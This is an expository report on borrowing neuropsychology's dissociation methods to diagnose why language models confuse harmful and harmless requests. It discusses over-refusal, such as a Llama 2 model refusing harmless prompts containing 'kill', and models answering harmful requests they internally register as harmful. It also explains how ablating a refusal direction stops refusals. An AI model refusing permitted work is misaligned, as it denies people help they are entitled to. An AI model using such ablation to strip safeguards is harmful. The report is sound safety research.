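# Using dissociation methods from neuropsychology to diagnose why a model fails a safety discrimination

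## Why can a model fail to tell safe from unsafe cases?

Developers train a language model, which is a neural network, on large amounts of text to produce more text. They then train it further to work as an assistant, and part of this training concerns which requests to refuse. The assistant should refuse to help poison a neighbor's dog, but it should answer a question about which garden plants are poisonous to dogs. A *safety discrimination* is a distinction that a model must draw to behave safely. The most familiar is between harmful and harmless requests, and another is between an operator's instructions and instructions that a stranger has planted in a web page.

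Models sometimes get these distinctions wrong, and the error alone rarely reveals the cause. Neuropsychologists, who study the mind through the effects of brain damage, face the same problem with patients. To infer the cause, they start from which abilities a patient has lost and which remain. How much this reasoning helps with a language model depends first on what the possible causes are.

### Hits, false alarms and the willingness to refuse

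*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) counts a refusal of an unsafe request as a hit and a refusal of a safe one as a false alarm. Neither rate is very informative alone, since a model that refused everything would have a perfect hit rate. For this reason, the model safety index launched in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) combines refusals of harmful requests and answers to harmless ones in a single score.

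Suppose a model refuses 80 of 100 harmful requests and 20 of 100 harmless ones. Its developer adds an instruction to be careful, and now it refuses 91 of the harmful requests and 37 of the harmless ones. It stops more harm, but it is no better at telling the two kinds apart. It just refuses more. Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology's mathematics, separates the two effects:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(H) + z(F)\,]$$

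Here $H$ is the hit rate, $F$ is the false-alarm rate, and $z$ converts a proportion to a position on the standard normal curve, so that $z(0.5) = 0$ and $z(0.8) \approx 0.84$. $d'$ measures how well refusals separate harmful requests from safe ones, and the criterion $c$ measures bias against refusing. In the invented case, $d'$ stays at about 1.7 while $c$ drops from 0 to about −0.5.

Real models behave much like this. Gupta and Tanwisuth gave 13 models the same requests under different system prompts, the instructions an operator places before a conversation. In all 13 models, the criterion was lower under prompts that put refusal first (0.30 on average) than under prompts that put answering first (0.55). Average $d'$ changed far less across the kinds of prompt, but it varied widely between models, from 0.98 for a DeepSeek model to 3.14 for GPT-6 Astra and 4.08 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The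 figures for the frontier models are rough because they rest on only 28 to 30 requests each.

Moving the criterion can be a sensible choice. For Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic deliberately set a wide safety margin on the classifiers that screen cybersecurity requests, accepting that they would still block some benign work. But a developer who wants to raise $d'$ needs to know what limits it, and $d'$ measures only behavior. Gupta and Tanwisuth warn that it does not directly measure whether a model recognizes harm.

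### Four causes

A model converts each request into long lists of numbers, called *activations*, and computes its reply from them. It can lose the distinction between safe and unsafe requests at several points in this process.

A model may fail because of *missing information*, meaning that the input does not contain what is needed to draw the distinction. For example, the owner of a safe and a burglar would both type, "How do I open a Harlow home safe if I don't have the code?" Since the same input has two different right answers, no model can get both right, however capable it is. *The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) generalizes this by treating the harm label as a function of the text, the intent behind it, and the context of use, including the person's role and authorization. A model receives only the text and whatever it happens to reveal about the intent and context.

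Cases like the safe are common in practice. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* gives the example of someone asking for the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework display, who could be planning a July 4th show or building explosives. OpenAI has made the same point about "find vulnerabilities in my code", which is equally useful to a defender and an attacker. Benchmarks may understate the problem because their makers prefer clear cases. Artificial Analysis, for example, deliberately leaves out areas such as data privacy, where context matters a lot.

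With an *unlearned feature*, the input contains the information needed to tell safe from unsafe, but the model has not learned to compute the distinction from it. For example, dock workers at one port might say "ghosting" a container when they mean deleting it from the customs record. A user asks, "What's the quickest way to ghost a container before Thursday?" Any customs officer there would recognize a request for help with smuggling. If the term never appeared in the model's training data, the model has no basis for recognizing this and may well explain how to empty a container quickly.

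In the third case, an *unread representation*, the model's activations carry the distinction between safe and unsafe cases, but the computation that produces its reply does not use it. For example, a model might write a letter intended to frighten an elderly neighbor into selling her house, yet answer yes when asked separately whether the request could cause harm. That answer is only suggestive, because the question itself may have prompted a computation that did not take place the first time. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found this mismatch in both directions in real models. Some harmful requests that a model answered still looked harmful in its activations, and some harmless requests that it refused looked harmless. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) reports that refusal in the open model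 OLMo-3 draws on only a small part of the moral content that the model represents, while refusal in a Llama model draws on such content broadly.

Last, an *entangled representation* encodes the distinction so that reading or changing it also reads or changes another feature. For example, a model that uses largely the same signal for harm and for violent vocabulary might refuse any sentence containing "kill". *Mitigating Exaggerated Safety in Large Language Models* (2024) lists harmless phrases that are affected, such as killing a process on a computer, killing time and killing bugs. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) calls such prompts "lexically unsafe but semantically safe". Early chat models handled them badly. When *XSTest* (2023) tested one version of Meta's Llama 2 on 25 prompts that a harmless setting makes safe, the model fully refused 24 and partly refused the other. The crude form of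 the error has since become rare enough that Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* page now marks the test as saturated, meaning it no longer separates good models from better ones.

The last cause, entanglement, is easy to confuse with an unlearned feature because both would produce the same refusals. If the model only detects the word "kill", it has not learned harm, and the keyword is a stand-in. In entanglement, the model does have a harm signal, but it is mixed with something else.

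These are causes of particular errors, not types of model, so one model can lack context for the question about the safe, lack the vocabulary for the question about the container, and refuse to explain how to kill a process.

### One error rate, four repairs

Four hypothetical models each receive 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. In each set, 60 of the harmful and 60 of the harmless requests are easy, and the model handles them correctly. The other 80 are hard, and the reason differs from model to model.

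The first model's hard requests are all like the one about the safe. It can only guess, so it refuses half of them, which adds 20 hits and 20 false alarms. The second model's 80 hard requests are in dockside slang, and it guesses in the same way. The third model's activations perfectly separate the harmful requests from the harmless ones among its 80 hard requests, but its refusal computation doesn't use this information and refuses half of each kind. The fourth model refuses any request containing "kill", which appears in 20 of its harmful hard requests and 20 of its harmless hard requests. All four models have 80 hits and 20 false alarms in total, so neither $d'$ nor the criterion distinguishes them.

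Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) study languages with little training text in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*. They write that two of the causes, failing to recognize harm and failing to act on it, are "observationally indistinguishable" when a model answers a harmful request. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Unread or Unenforced?*, make the same point about content guards, the separate classifiers that screen requests for a main model, and add that the two failures have opposite remedies. Further training on verdicts is the right remedy if the guard represented the harmful content, but it won't help if the guard never did.

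Each of the four causes has its own repair. When information is missing, the repair is to supply more context. In Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), for example, security professionals prove who they are with a government ID or a business registration, and Anthropic then loosens its cyber safeguards for their accounts according to the tier they qualify for. This gives the system as a whole a fact that the request lacks. When nobody can supply the context, a developer can reduce the consequences of guessing wrong about who is asking. OpenAI did this by training GPT-5 to give general, safe help with the fireworks question and to withhold the detailed instructions.

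When a model has not learned a feature, it needs more training that teaches the missing concept. For example, a thousand more examples of refusing bomb recipes will not teach it what "ghosting a container" means.

When a model represents harmfulness but doesn't act on it, the fix is to strengthen the link between that representation and the model's behavior. *HARC* (2026) describes a fine-tuning method (further training of a finished model) that ties the internal signal for harmfulness to the internal signal for refusal. The same method would probably make the model that refuses requests containing "kill" refuse even more harmless requests, because its harmfulness signal also responds to alarming words. That model needs training that separates harmfulness from alarming vocabulary, for instance on pairs of requests that share the alarming word but differ in whether they are harmful.

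The easiest response to any of the four causes is to tell the model to be more careful. This shifts the model's criterion for calling a case unsafe but, on the evidence from the 13 models, does little else.

### Looking inside the model

Since behavior on the failing requests does not settle the cause, researchers also measure and alter what happens between the request and the reply.

A model breaks text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of *layers*, often several dozen. Each token has its own list of numbers, typically a few thousand, called its *activations*, and each layer revises that list. The list can also be treated as a position in a space with one dimension per number, and most of the terms used to describe activations come from this geometric picture.

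A *direction* is a line in that space along which some feature varies. The usual way to find one is simple. Researchers run a few hundred harmful and harmless requests through the model, average the activations of each group at one layer, and subtract one average from the other. Aziz and colleagues scale the result to length one, call it $v$, and give each request $x$ a harmfulness score

$$s(x) = h(x)^{\top} v$$

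where $h(x)$ is the request's activation at the last token. The score records how far along the line the request lies.

A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property from a model's activations. The score above becomes a probe once researchers choose a threshold and label everything beyond it harmful. A probe should be simple because the early layers contain the whole request in some form, so a powerful enough classifier could compute harmfulness itself, and its success would reveal little about the model.

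Researchers use the *AUC* (area under the curve) to grade a probe without choosing a threshold. The curve plots hits against false alarms, and the area under it is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The formula that Gupta and Tanwisuth use to convert $d'$ into an AUC gives about 0.88 for the four invented models.

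A high AUC on broad data doesn't show that a probe can tell harmful requests from harmless ones on the same topic. Schwarz built probes for five models from broad collections of harmful and harmless requests, and they reached AUCs of 0.996 to 0.999 on other broad data. Their AUCs fell to between 0.701 and 0.860 on 70 pairs of requests that shared a topic, where only one request in each pair asked for something harmful. At the threshold carried over from the broad data, the probe for a Llama variant flagged 69 of the 70 harmless requests. The probes were probably relying partly on topic. The activations did contain the distinction between harmful and harmless requests, since new probes trained on matched pairs recovered it in all three models that Schwarz tested.

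Even a perfect probe shows only that information is present in the model. It does not show that the model's verdict depends on that information, as Zhang and colleagues stress about their own measurements. To test that, a researcher has to change the information inside the model and see whether the verdict changes.

*Ablation* means removing or replacing part of a model's weights (the numbers that training sets) or its activations, and seeing what changes. Ablating a direction $v$ means subtracting from each activation $h$ its component along $v$: $h \leftarrow h - v v^{\top} h$. *Steering* adds the direction, scaled by a chosen $\lambda$, to strengthen the feature: $h \leftarrow h + \lambda v$. If refusals stop after the ablation, or appear on harmless requests after the steering, then the direction has some influence on refusal.

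Learning what kind of influence a direction has requires a second task. Zhao and colleagues steered models on harmless instructions along two directions, one for harmfulness and one for refusal. Both made the models refuse, so refusals alone could not distinguish the two directions. The researchers then appended a question to each instruction, asking whether it could cause harm. Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from no to yes, while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at no.

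### Why look to neuropsychology

Neuropsychologists have long faced this problem with far poorer tools. Suppose a man who has had a stroke cannot name a picture of a harmonica. His eyesight may be too damaged to make out the picture, he may never have known the word, he may know what the object is but be unable to retrieve its name, or he may confuse it with other instruments. His naming test score would be the same in each case, just as the four invented models all have 80 hits and 20 false alarms.

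To find out why a patient can't name a pictured musical instrument, an examiner gives him other tasks, such as copying the picture, miming how to play the instrument, or naming it from its sound. Each task shares some steps with naming a picture and skips others, so the pattern of successes and failures narrows down which step is impaired. Neuropsychologists most prize the double dissociation, in which a second patient shows the reverse pattern.

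## What do neuropsychologists infer from a dissociation?

The psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber defined the double dissociation in 1955. *Quantifying Dissociations in Neuropsychological Research* (Bates, Appelbaum and colleagues, 2003) traces the idea behind it to the physician Bouillaud, who argued in 1825 that two activities are separate if damage can disrupt each without the other. Teuber explained why it is not enough to show this in only one direction.

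### Teuber's argument

Teuber started from the finding that damage to both temporal lobes, at the sides of the brain, impairs visual discrimination, the ability to tell things apart by sight. If a patient with this damage can still tell things apart by touch, that is a *single dissociation*, in which damage impairs one task and spares another. A single dissociation is not enough to show that the temporal lobes serve vision and not touch.

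Davies (2010), in *Double Dissociation*, connects Teuber's doubts about this step to Karl Lashley's experiments on rats. Lashley found that rats lose the habit of running a complex maze after damage to more than 15% of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, wherever the damage is. They can still run a simpler maze after losing as much as half of the cortex. A rat missing a third of its cortex would therefore fail the complex maze and pass the simple one, even if both habits relied on the same tissue, because the simple habit survives more damage. In the same way, the temporal lobes might serve both vision and touch, with touch surviving more damage than vision.

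Now add a second patient, B, whose injury is somewhere else and who can tell things apart by sight but not by touch. Together with the first patient, A, this is a *double dissociation*, and the argument runs as follows:

1. A has lost visual discrimination, so vision probably depends on the area that A's injury damaged.
2. B still has visual discrimination, so vision probably does not depend on the area that B's injury damaged.
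3. B has lost touch and kept vision, so touch cannot simply be the hardier ability.
4. A's intact touch therefore needs another explanation, and the obvious one is that touch does not depend on the area that A's injury damaged.

The conclusion is that vision and touch depend on different areas, but this doesn't show that the temporal lobes serve vision alone. They might also serve hearing, for example. Teuber had no evidence on whether temporal damage affects the ability to tell sound patterns apart.

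Teuber wanted to know where in the brain an ability is located, so his definition required the two patients to have injuries in different places. Cognitive neuropsychologists, whose field developed later, in the 1960s, instead try to identify the components of the mind. Their definition drops the requirement about location and keeps only the two opposite patterns of performance.

### Two patients with opposite memory problems

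In 1953 a surgeon removed the inner part of both temporal lobes from HM, a 27-year-old man with severe epilepsy. His seizures became much rarer, but he could no longer form lasting memories of most events. *Further Analysis of the Hippocampal Amnesic Syndrome* (Milner, Corkin and Teuber, 1968) describes his condition 14 years later. After six months of weekdays at a rehabilitation center, doing jobs such as mounting cigarette lighters on cardboard, he could not describe the place or the work. In 1962 he had scored 118 on an intelligence test but only 64 on the matching memory scale. Yet he could repeat six digits forward and five backward, which is roughly normal. Milner and her colleagues concluded that his short-term memory worked and that the failure was in the transition to long-term storage.

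*The Selective Impairment of Auditory Verbal Short-Term Memory* (Warrington and Shallice, 1969) describes KF, who had the opposite problem. He had fractured the left side of his skull in a motorcycle accident 11 years earlier. When he heard two digits, he repeated both correctly on only 12 of 20 trials. With four digits, he succeeded once in 20 trials. But he learned a list of ten words in seven trials, while healthy people needed nine on average, and two months later he still recalled seven of the ten. On a standard test of learning word pairs, he scored 14.5, against an average of 15.7 for his age group.

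A man might fail to repeat digits because he cannot make them out, cannot say them, or cannot keep them in memory. Warrington and Shallice used two tasks to separate these possibilities. In one, KF listened to long lists of digits and tapped whenever he heard a particular one. He caught all 20 and tapped wrongly only once in 60 other digits, so he was hearing them well enough. In the other, he pointed to the digits on a card instead of saying them. Overall he did no better, so speech was not the main obstacle either. The remaining explanation was that he had trouble holding several items in memory at once. These tasks served much the same purpose as the question about harm that Zhao and colleagues appended to tell two directions apart in a language model.

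KF's case was a surprise because, in the model of memory that dominated the 1960s, information could reach long-term memory only by passing through the short-term store. Long-term learning therefore needed everything that short-term memory needed, plus something more. HM fits this model, since he could have lost just the "something more". KF's case conflicts with it, because if his short-term store could reliably hold only one digit, very little should have reached long-term memory. Davies recounts that when Elizabeth Warrington first suggested this interpretation to Tim Shallice, he told her it was "theoretically impossible". The case moved opinion towards models with a route into long-term memory that bypasses the store used for repeating spoken digits.

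So KF was the main evidence against the old model, and HM weakened one possible defence of it. Without HM, a defender could have argued that repeating digits is more demanding than learning a word list, so any general weakening of memory would affect digit repetition first. That argument is hard to reconcile with HM, who could repeat digits but could not learn word lists.

Patients like KF generally have little trouble learning new associations between familiar items but do have trouble learning new words (Norris, 2017, *Short-Term Memory and Long-Term Memory are Still Different*). The usual description of KF as having intact long-term memory therefore needs qualifying. Warrington and Shallice tested his learning with familiar words and pictures, so their evidence for a route that bypasses the short-term store is limited to familiar material.

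### Three assumptions

HM and KF were two people with two injuries, and the conclusion is about how memory works in everyone. Davies sets out three assumptions that connect the two:

- *Modularity*: the normal mind contains modules, components that damage can impair independently and that serve some tasks and not others.
- *Subtractivity*: damage impairs or removes components, or the connections between them, and adds none.
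- *Universality*: all normal subjects share one architecture, meaning the same components connected in the same way.

Given these assumptions, the two patients' results suggest that the normal system has one component that is needed for repeating digits but not for learning words, and another for which the reverse is true. If subtractivity were false, KF might have been learning with machinery that developed only after his accident. If universality were false, he and HM might have started out with different memory systems.

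The main objection to modularity is that the mind may not be divided into modules at all, since networks whose parts all interact can also produce double dissociations. Martha Farah raised this objection in 1994, and *Systemic neuropsychology* (2026) restates it. Goldberg, in *Rise and fall of modular orthodoxy*, adds that theorists can too easily explain any new observation by inventing a new module. The usual defense is pragmatic. Fischer-Baum and Campana (2017), in *Neuroplasticity and the logic of cognitive neuropsychology*, argue that the best support for all these assumptions is the method's record, since other kinds of evidence have backed up the theories it led to. That is a reasonable defense of modules for which such evidence exists, but it gives little support to a module proposed on the basis of a single new dissociation.

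Critics of subtractivity point out that the brain changes after an injury. For example, when a stroke damages an area on the left side that responds to written words, brain scans often show the matching area on the right becoming more active during reading. Fischer-Baum and Campana reply that the brain can change in this way without the mind gaining a new component. The same function may have moved to a new place, or the patient may be relying on a weak right-sided pathway that everybody has but healthy readers hardly use.

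Makin and Krakauer (2023), in *Against cortical reorganisation*, go further and deny that spared cortex takes on new functions. They describe an experiment in which a stroke destroyed the patch of a mouse's cortex that handles one whisker. Cells in the neighboring patches did not switch to that whisker. Some had already responded to it before the stroke, and these became more responsive, but only when the researchers plucked the other whiskers, forcing the mouse to rely on it. If Makin and Krakauer are right, subtractivity is a safer assumption than its critics think.

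Even if subtractivity holds, a patient can work around the damage by using intact components in a new way, and this can mislead an examiner. KF had 11 years to adapt before his tests. If he had found an unusual way to memorize words, his normal scores would be poor evidence about the usual way.

Critics of the universality assumption object that people may differ before they are injured. Davies's version of the assumption allows a component to work better in one person than in another, but treats its complete absence as abnormal. Goldberg objects that one striking case proves only that the pattern exists in at least one person. Skeptics about patients like KF argue that such patients are rare and may have had an unusual organization of language even before their injuries.

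Bormann, Seyboth and colleagues (2025) tried to answer this objection by reporting more patients in *A double dissociation between memory span and word processing among neurological patients*. An earlier search of the literature from 1969 to 2015 had found 20 patients who were bad at repeating lists but could process single words. The 2025 study added nine more, the largest single group so far. All nine did badly at repeating lists of digits, letters and words, although they could recognize, understand and produce single words. It seems unlikely that all of these people had unusual brains to begin with. But only one patient in the study, a woman called HS, showed the opposite pattern, so the objection still has some force in her case.

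### Why deficits that occur together reveal less

When one ability fails without the other, this suggests that the two depend on separate components. When both fail together, the evidence that they depend on a single component is much weaker, because a stroke or a blow to the head will often damage separate components that lie close together in the brain.

KF, for instance, also spelled at the level of a six-year-old. Spelling may depend on the short-term store that he had lost, or it may have its own component that the same injury happened to damage. We cannot tell which from KF's scores alone.

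HM also had an associated deficit, a loss of some sensitivity to touch in his hands and more in his feet. Milner and colleagues did not treat this as part of his memory disorder, partly because it may have predated the operation and partly because other patients with similar amnesia had normal sensation. One such patient is enough to show that the amnesia can occur without the sensory loss. Finding both deficits in many patients would not prove that they must occur together.

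Severity is a further problem. Bates and colleagues point out that a worse injury tends to lower scores on most tests at once, and that differences in education before the injury can also raise or lower scores together. In two large groups of patients at a hospital in Rome, the pairs of tests they examined had correlations of 0.21 to 0.84. A shared component could explain these correlations, but differences in severity and education would also produce them between tests that rely on separate components.

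Psychologists disagree about whether short-term memory has its own store. Some hold that it doesn't, and that people remember a list of words by keeping their long-term knowledge of those words active. They cite studies of aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage, in which patients who process words poorly also tend to remember shorter lists. That correlation fits their view, but it also fits the view that there is a separate store, which tends to be damaged by the same injuries as the language system.

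### Proof or best explanation?

Teuber wrote that a double dissociation was "what is needed for conclusive proof" that a function is specific to an area. In the classical formulation given by Bates and colleagues, "it must be concluded" from a double dissociation that two independent functions lie behind the two tasks. Other neuropsychologists were more careful from early on. In 1968 Lawrence Weiskrantz wrote of "the logical insufficiency of double dissociation for drawing an inference", though he later called the argument pragmatic, "but no less valuable for that".

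Davies agrees with Weiskrantz, and doubts that many neuropsychologists ever believed in a special rule for inferring modules from double dissociations. A theory that explains some evidence always goes beyond it, so the evidence can never strictly imply the theory. This applies to evidence from reaction times as well as from brain injuries. On Davies's account, neuropsychologists use *inference to the best explanation*. They compare the available explanations by how probable each is, given everything else they know, and how well it would explain the pattern if it were true.

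Two systems can produce a double dissociation even if they share most of their parts, as long as each has at least one part that the other lacks. KF and HM, for example, could both have used the same machinery for hearing and producing words. "Separate modules" therefore should not be read as "entirely separate systems", which is only the boldest explanation. Chater's *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?* bases a challenge to the inference on a case where the mechanisms for two tasks overlap almost completely.

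Other explanations don't involve separate modules. The dissociation may be due to chance: Bates and colleagues warn that if a test is unreliable, two patients can show opposite patterns on one day that would vanish on another. It may also be a resource artifact, which arises when the two tasks depend differently on the same damaged resource. Some definitions of double dissociation don't exclude such artifacts. Finally, a system without the relevant modules can produce a double dissociation, as the psychologist David Plaut found when he simulated damage to a neural network.

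The philosopher Clark Glymour argued in 1994 that, with so many candidate architectures, patterns of lost and spared abilities may not be enough to discover the mind's true one. Davies replies that this standard is too high, and that the patterns only need to add support for one theory over another, as evidence does in any other science.

How much a dissociation shifts neuropsychologists' views depends on what the competing theories allow. KF had a large effect because the leading model of memory ruled out a patient like him. The same happened in research on reading. According to the leading theory, readers must convert print into sound before they can get its meaning. But a patient called GR read "guilty" aloud as "hangman". The sounds were all wrong but the meaning was clearly related, so he must have reached something of the meaning without the sound. Both cases counted against a theory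 without a second patient who showed the opposite pattern. Adding such a patient, which makes a double dissociation, is most useful when no theory makes such a sharp prediction and the main rival explanation is that one task is harder.

Researchers still disagree about what dissociations show about short-term memory. Bormann and colleagues call their double dissociation "unequivocal evidence" that short-term and long-term memory are functionally independent. Their nine patients named at least 18 of 20 pictures and repeated an average of 24 out of 60 lists of digits. HS named only 10 pictures but repeated 39 lists. If people remember lists by activating their knowledge of words, HS should have repeated fewer lists than the others, because her word processing was much worse.

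"Unequivocal" is too strong. HS was well below the healthy average of 55 lists, and the best of the nine patients, with 35, did not differ significantly from her. Logie (2026), in *The status and interpretation of neuropsychological evidence*, is broadly sympathetic to the study but points out that HS could repeat single words. This suggests she still had access to their sounds, which could have helped her with the lists.

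The psychologists Steve Majerus, Nelson Cowan and Klaus Oberauer reject the conclusion altogether. One of their arguments relies on a computer model of word repetition that has no separate short-term store, yet makes errors like those of a real patient when its activation fades faster. Bormann (2026), in *Both dissociations need to be considered*, replies that the same change makes the model worse at naming pictures, which the nine patients did normally, and that nobody has shown that the model can reproduce HS's pattern. Majerus, Cowan and Oberauer also suggest that the patients may have lost a mechanism that keeps track of the order of items or holds them in attention. Bormann answers that such a general loss should also affect memory for sequences of locations, but in preliminary results four patients remembered longer sequences of locations than of words or digits.

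These disagreements also affect the diagnosis of individual patients. To diagnose a patient, an examiner has to start from some model of the normal system and ask which damage to it would produce the patient's scores. If a new patient had scores like KF's, Bormann would diagnose a damaged short-term store, while Majerus and his colleagues could diagnose a problem with keeping items in order.

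## When can one weakened resource look like two separate mechanisms?

Majerus and his colleagues suspect that patients like KF have lost something general. Such a loss can still spare some tasks. Chater and Ganis (1991), in *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes*, point out that many people who walk normally can hardly run. Walking and running use the same body, but running needs more air and stamina, so it fails first.

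One weakened resource can look like two separate mechanisms when one task is harder than the other. Tim Shallice called this a *resource artifact*. Davies quotes Shallice's example of a patient who can read common words but not rare ones. This pattern is not good evidence of a separate reading system for rare words, because rare words are harder to read.

### Performance/resource curves

A "resource" here is whatever a component has less of after damage. Davies also requires that performance on a task never improve as the amount of the resource falls. A graph of the score against the amount left, called the task's *performance/resource curve*, must therefore be *non-decreasing*. It can otherwise have any shape, and two tasks that use the same component can have different curves.

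Bates and colleagues describe three shapes for the relationship between a task's score and the amount of resource available. If the relationship is a straight line, losing a tenth of the resource lowers the score by a tenth. Researchers often assume this shape, although it is fairly rare in studies of attention. Scores on a well-practiced task tend to stay near the maximum until much of the resource is gone, then drop sharply. Other tasks have an S-shaped curve, on which losing up to 30% of the resource makes almost no measurable difference.

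If the curve for running lies below the curve for walking at every level of stamina, no amount of exhaustion will produce someone who can run but not walk. This is why neuropsychologists expected a double dissociation to rule out resource artifacts. But curves can also cross, as in this invented example:

| Resource left | Score on task I | Score on task II |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 100 |
| 70% (case A) | 95 | 70 |
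| 50% | 60 | 50 |
| 30% (case B) | 20 | 30 |
| 10% | 2 | 10 |

Performance on task II declines in step with the resource, while performance on task I withstands mild damage and then collapses. Cases A and B have damage to the same component and differ only in how severe it is. A scores 25 points higher on task I than on task II, and B scores 10 points higher on task II than on task I. An examiner who asked only which task each patient does better would report a double dissociation. But A scores higher than B on both tasks, which is a clue that the two cases differ only in severity.

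### The crossover condition

Shallice's solution was to compare the patients with each other on each task. The *crossover condition* requires that A beats B on task I and that B beats A on task II. One resource cannot produce this if both curves are non-decreasing. Let $r_A$ and $r_B$ be the amounts of the resource that the two patients have left, and let $f_I$ and $f_{II}$ be the curves for the two tasks:

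1. A beats B on task I, so $f_I(r_A) > f_I(r_B)$.
2. Because $f_I$ never falls as the resource grows, A must have more of the resource: $r_A > r_B$.
3. Because $f_{II}$ never falls either, $f_{II}(r_A) \geq f_{II}(r_B)$.
4. B therefore cannot beat A on task II.

HM and KF meet the condition, since HM was better at repeating digits and KF was better at learning words. A difference in a single "memory strength" can't explain both results, because that strength would have to be higher in each man than in the other.

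The aphasia patient HS is a less clear case. She meets the condition when compared with the average of the nine patients with the opposite problem, but not when compared with the one who repeated the most lists, whose score did not differ significantly from hers.

Shallice (1991), in *Précis of From neuropsychology to mental structure*, recommends "classical" and "strong" dissociations to minimize artifacts. In a classical dissociation, the patient is impaired on one task and normal on the other. In a strong one, the patient is impaired on both but much worse on one of them. Davies explains why even two opposite classical dissociations may not be enough. Suppose normal scores start at 80 on both tasks. Patient A scores 97 on task I and 79 on task II, while patient B scores 60 and 81. Each patient has one normal and one impaired score, with a large gap between them. But the patients differ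 by only two points on task II, and a second test might well reverse their order. A single resource could then explain both patients' scores if A has slightly more of it than B, in a range where a small change in the resource greatly affects performance on task I but barely affects task II. To rule this out, the differences between A and B have to be statistically significant on both tasks.

Even a significant crossover shows only that more than one resource is involved, not that each task has its own mechanism. Davies describes a system in which both tasks use the same two components, but task I relies more on one and task II on the other. Partial damage to either component can then produce one half of a double dissociation. In Chater and Ganis's example, a blister in one spot can make it impossible to throw a javelin while leaving rope climbing more or less intact, and a blister slightly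 to the side can do the reverse, though both activities use the same hand.

### Opposite dissociations in one network

In *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, Bullinaria reports simulations in which a single artificial neural network shows opposite dissociations. The network had 10 input units, 100 hidden units and 10 output units, and it learned to turn one string of ten binary digits into another. For 200 *regular* items, the correct output followed a single rule, which was to copy the input digits in a fixed order. For 20 *irregular* items, the correct output was random, so no rule could predict it. English verbs are similarly mixed, since "walk" becomes "walked" but "go" becomes "went".

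Such networks learn an item better if it is regular and if it appears often in training. Bullinaria illustrates the effect of regularity with a network that learned to read words aloud. Extra training on "dint" improved its reading of "tint", because the two words need similar changes to the network's weights. Extra training on "pint" made its reading of "tint" worse, and extra training on "comb" had little effect. Irregular items therefore depend on repetition, because they lack the reinforcement that regular items give each other.

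Damage tends to destroy items in the reverse order of learning. Each output unit adds up the signals that reach it, and Bullinaria counted its answer as correct if the total was beyond 2.2 in the right direction. Well-learned items finish training far beyond that threshold. As connections disappear, the totals shrink towards zero, and the items closest to the threshold fail first. The undamaged network's accuracy doesn't show which items are most vulnerable, because an item just past the threshold and one far past it both count as correct.

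Bullinaria then varied the frequency of irregular items relative to regular ones over five orders of magnitude. Damage destroyed mainly the irregular items when they were rare, and mainly the regular items when the irregular ones were very frequent. At a ratio of about 30 to 1, both effects occurred in the same network, with a little damage destroying mostly regular items and a lot of damage destroying mostly irregular ones. This is the pattern in the table above, with the frequent irregular items as task I. It appeared whether Bullinaria removed hidden units or connections.

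With only one type of damage, this is an ordinary resource artifact, because the lightly damaged network does better on both kinds of item. But Bullinaria also found a true crossover by comparing a network that had lost hidden units with one that had lost connections. This is consistent with the proof, which assumes that one number describes how much resource is left. Losing units and losing connections affect regular and irregular items at different relative rates, so no single number can describe both types of damage.

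The crossover needed two types of damage and a careful balance of frequency and regularity. Bullinaria argues that languages create a similar balance naturally, which makes the setup less contrived than it may seem. Irregular words tend to disappear or become regular unless people use them often, so the surviving ones are mostly frequent. He leaves the question of whether this explains any real patient to be settled case by case.

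The same two factors had already misled at least one researcher, Virginia Marchman, who trained a network on English past tenses and concluded that regular verbs were more vulnerable to damage than irregular ones. But her irregular verbs had appeared up to 15 times as often as the regular ones. Bullinaria reproduced the result and argues that Marchman mistook an effect of frequency for an effect of regularity.

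A safety researcher could make Marchman's mistake. Suppose an ablation leaves a model refusing bomb recipes but not requests for help with smuggling. This might suggest separate mechanisms for violence and smuggling. It could also mean that bomb recipes were much more common in the model's safety training, so those refusals started out stronger and could weaken more before failing.

### When one process helps one task and hurts another

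The proof of the crossover condition assumes that more of the resource never makes either task worse. Safety tasks can easily break this assumption. The first two rows below show the invented model from the start of the report, before and after its developer told it to be careful. The third row shows a damaged version.

| Version of the model | Harmful requests refused (of 100) | Harmless requests answered (of 100) |
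|---|---|---|
| Original | 80 | 80 |
| Told to be careful | 91 | 63 |
| Damaged | 60 | 60 |

The careful version beats the original at refusing harmful requests, and the original beats the careful version at answering harmless ones. This crossover occurs even though only the model's willingness to refuse has changed. More willingness raises the first score and lowers the second, so one of the two curves decreases and the proof no longer applies. A researcher who treated these as two abilities would find a double dissociation between them by changing the system prompt.

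Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, proposed a stricter pattern that avoids this problem. They call it a *reversed association* and define it as any nonmonotonic relation between two tasks. In practice, the two scores move in the same direction in one comparison and in opposite directions in another. The three versions of the model show this, because both scores fall from the original to the damaged version, but one rises and the other falls from the original to the careful version.

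Kadlec and van Rooij explain in *Beyond Existence* why a single process cannot make two scores move together in one comparison and in opposite directions in another if each task's curve runs in only one direction. The scores always move together if both curves rise or both fall, and always move in opposite directions if one rises and the other falls. The table shows both kinds of movement, so explaining it requires at least two processes. In signal detection terms, the careful version has a different criterion $c$ and nearly the same $d'$, while the damaged version has a lower $d'$ and the same criterion.

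When a researcher has good reason to think that every curve runs in the same direction, Kadlec and van Rooij agree that an ordinary crossover is enough to reject a single process. They also correct Dunn and Kirsner on what a reversed association proves. Dunn and Kirsner had concluded that the processes must vary independently of one another. Kadlec and van Rooij give a counterexample in which one process has strength $p$, the other has strength $-p^2$, and the score on task I is their sum:

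$$t_I = p - p^2$$

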